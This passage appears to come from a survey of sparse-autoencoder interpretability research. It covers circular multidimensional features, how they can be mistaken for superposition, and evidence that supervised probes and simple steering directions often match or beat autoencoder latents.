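In the argument for superposition, each latent's direction counts as a separate feature, but some features may need several dimensions. Bereska and colleagues cite work by Engels and colleagues, who found that language models arrange some concepts of time in circles.

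Suppose a model places the seven days of the week evenly around a circle in a plane. A dictionary with seven latents can give each day its own direction and reconstruct each exactly with one active latent. The latents would be easy to explain, and replacing Monday's latent with Friday's would change the model's answer as expected. If all days are equally common, the entropy measure gives $F=7$ and $\psi=3.5$.

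This arrangement can be described as seven features stored in two dimensions, which is superposition, or as one two-dimensional feature, the position in the week, which needs no superposition. The reconstructions are identical under both descriptions, but how the model uses the plane can distinguish them. Moving three days ahead is a rotation by three sevenths of a circle, whichever day it starts from. If later layers compute dates by such rotations, the circle is the better description. If they only read off individual days, seven separate features may describe the model just as well.

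The table for evenly scattered points also applies to a quantity that varies continuously around a circle, such as the time of day. Each doubling of the dictionary cuts the error to about a quarter, and no number of latents is the correct one. As the dictionary grows, it divides the circle into shorter arcs, which looks like feature splitting. But with seven separate directions, the error reaches zero at seven latents, and further latents bring no improvement. Continued splitting is therefore a reason to suspect a curved feature, though hierarchies of general and specific concepts can also cause it.

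Another warning sign is a group of latents that are rarely active together but whose decoder directions lie in one plane. Researchers can plot the activations in that plane and look for a ring, or test whether moving an activation around the ring changes the output smoothly. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe newer methods for finding subspaces or curved surfaces instead of single directions. Counting subspaces or surfaces instead of directions can change the answer to whether a layer has more features than dimensions.

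### Comparisons with supervised probes

A supervised probe is a classifier trained on a network's activations with labelled examples of a concept. It is a demanding baseline because a code computed from an activation cannot contain more information than the activation. A sparse autoencoder can help only by presenting the information in a form that is easier to learn from.

This should matter most when labels are scarce or unreliable. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, by Kantamneni and colleagues, therefore tests both approaches on small datasets, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test data that differ from the training data. Probes on autoencoder latents sometimes did better on individual datasets, but adding them to a collection of ordinary probes did not consistently improve results. Pooling latents over all the tokens of a text initially looked better, but Lamsiyah and colleagues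 note that much of this advantage disappeared when ordinary probes could also pool information across tokens.

Simple directions can beat latents at steering too. Lamsiyah and colleagues report a benchmark for controlling the language of a model's answers. Adding the difference between average activations in two languages scored 84.5, while doing the same with autoencoder latents scored 42.3. The two methods' best settings used different layers, so the autoencoder may not account for the whole gap.

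These results matter for detecting or controlling a known concept, but they are much weaker evidence about superposition. A probe uses labels to find one direction, and it would work whether the other features were at right angles to that direction or overlapped with it. An autoencoder could identify the network's features correctly and still perform worse than a probe, because its reconstruction discards some information or because the concept is spread over several latents. Finding concepts that nobody thought to label is a different task, which a probe can't do.

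A latent's success at a task doesn't show that it is part of the network's own computation either. Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, looked for latents that predict when two Gemma 3 models will answer multiple-choice questions wrongly. They used eight datasets and varied the prompt wording and answer order. Many latents predicted errors, but some mainly tracked the format, the topic or the letter of the correct option.

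After filtering out such latents, Nourbakhsh and colleagues changed the remaining ones individually. This shifted the models' preferences between answers more than changing randomly chosen active latents did, and corrected more wrong answers. But corrections were still rare, and the same change could favour the right answer under one prompt format and a wrong answer under another. They concluded that the latents reflect competition between answers in a particular context, and are not the mechanism that produces the errors.
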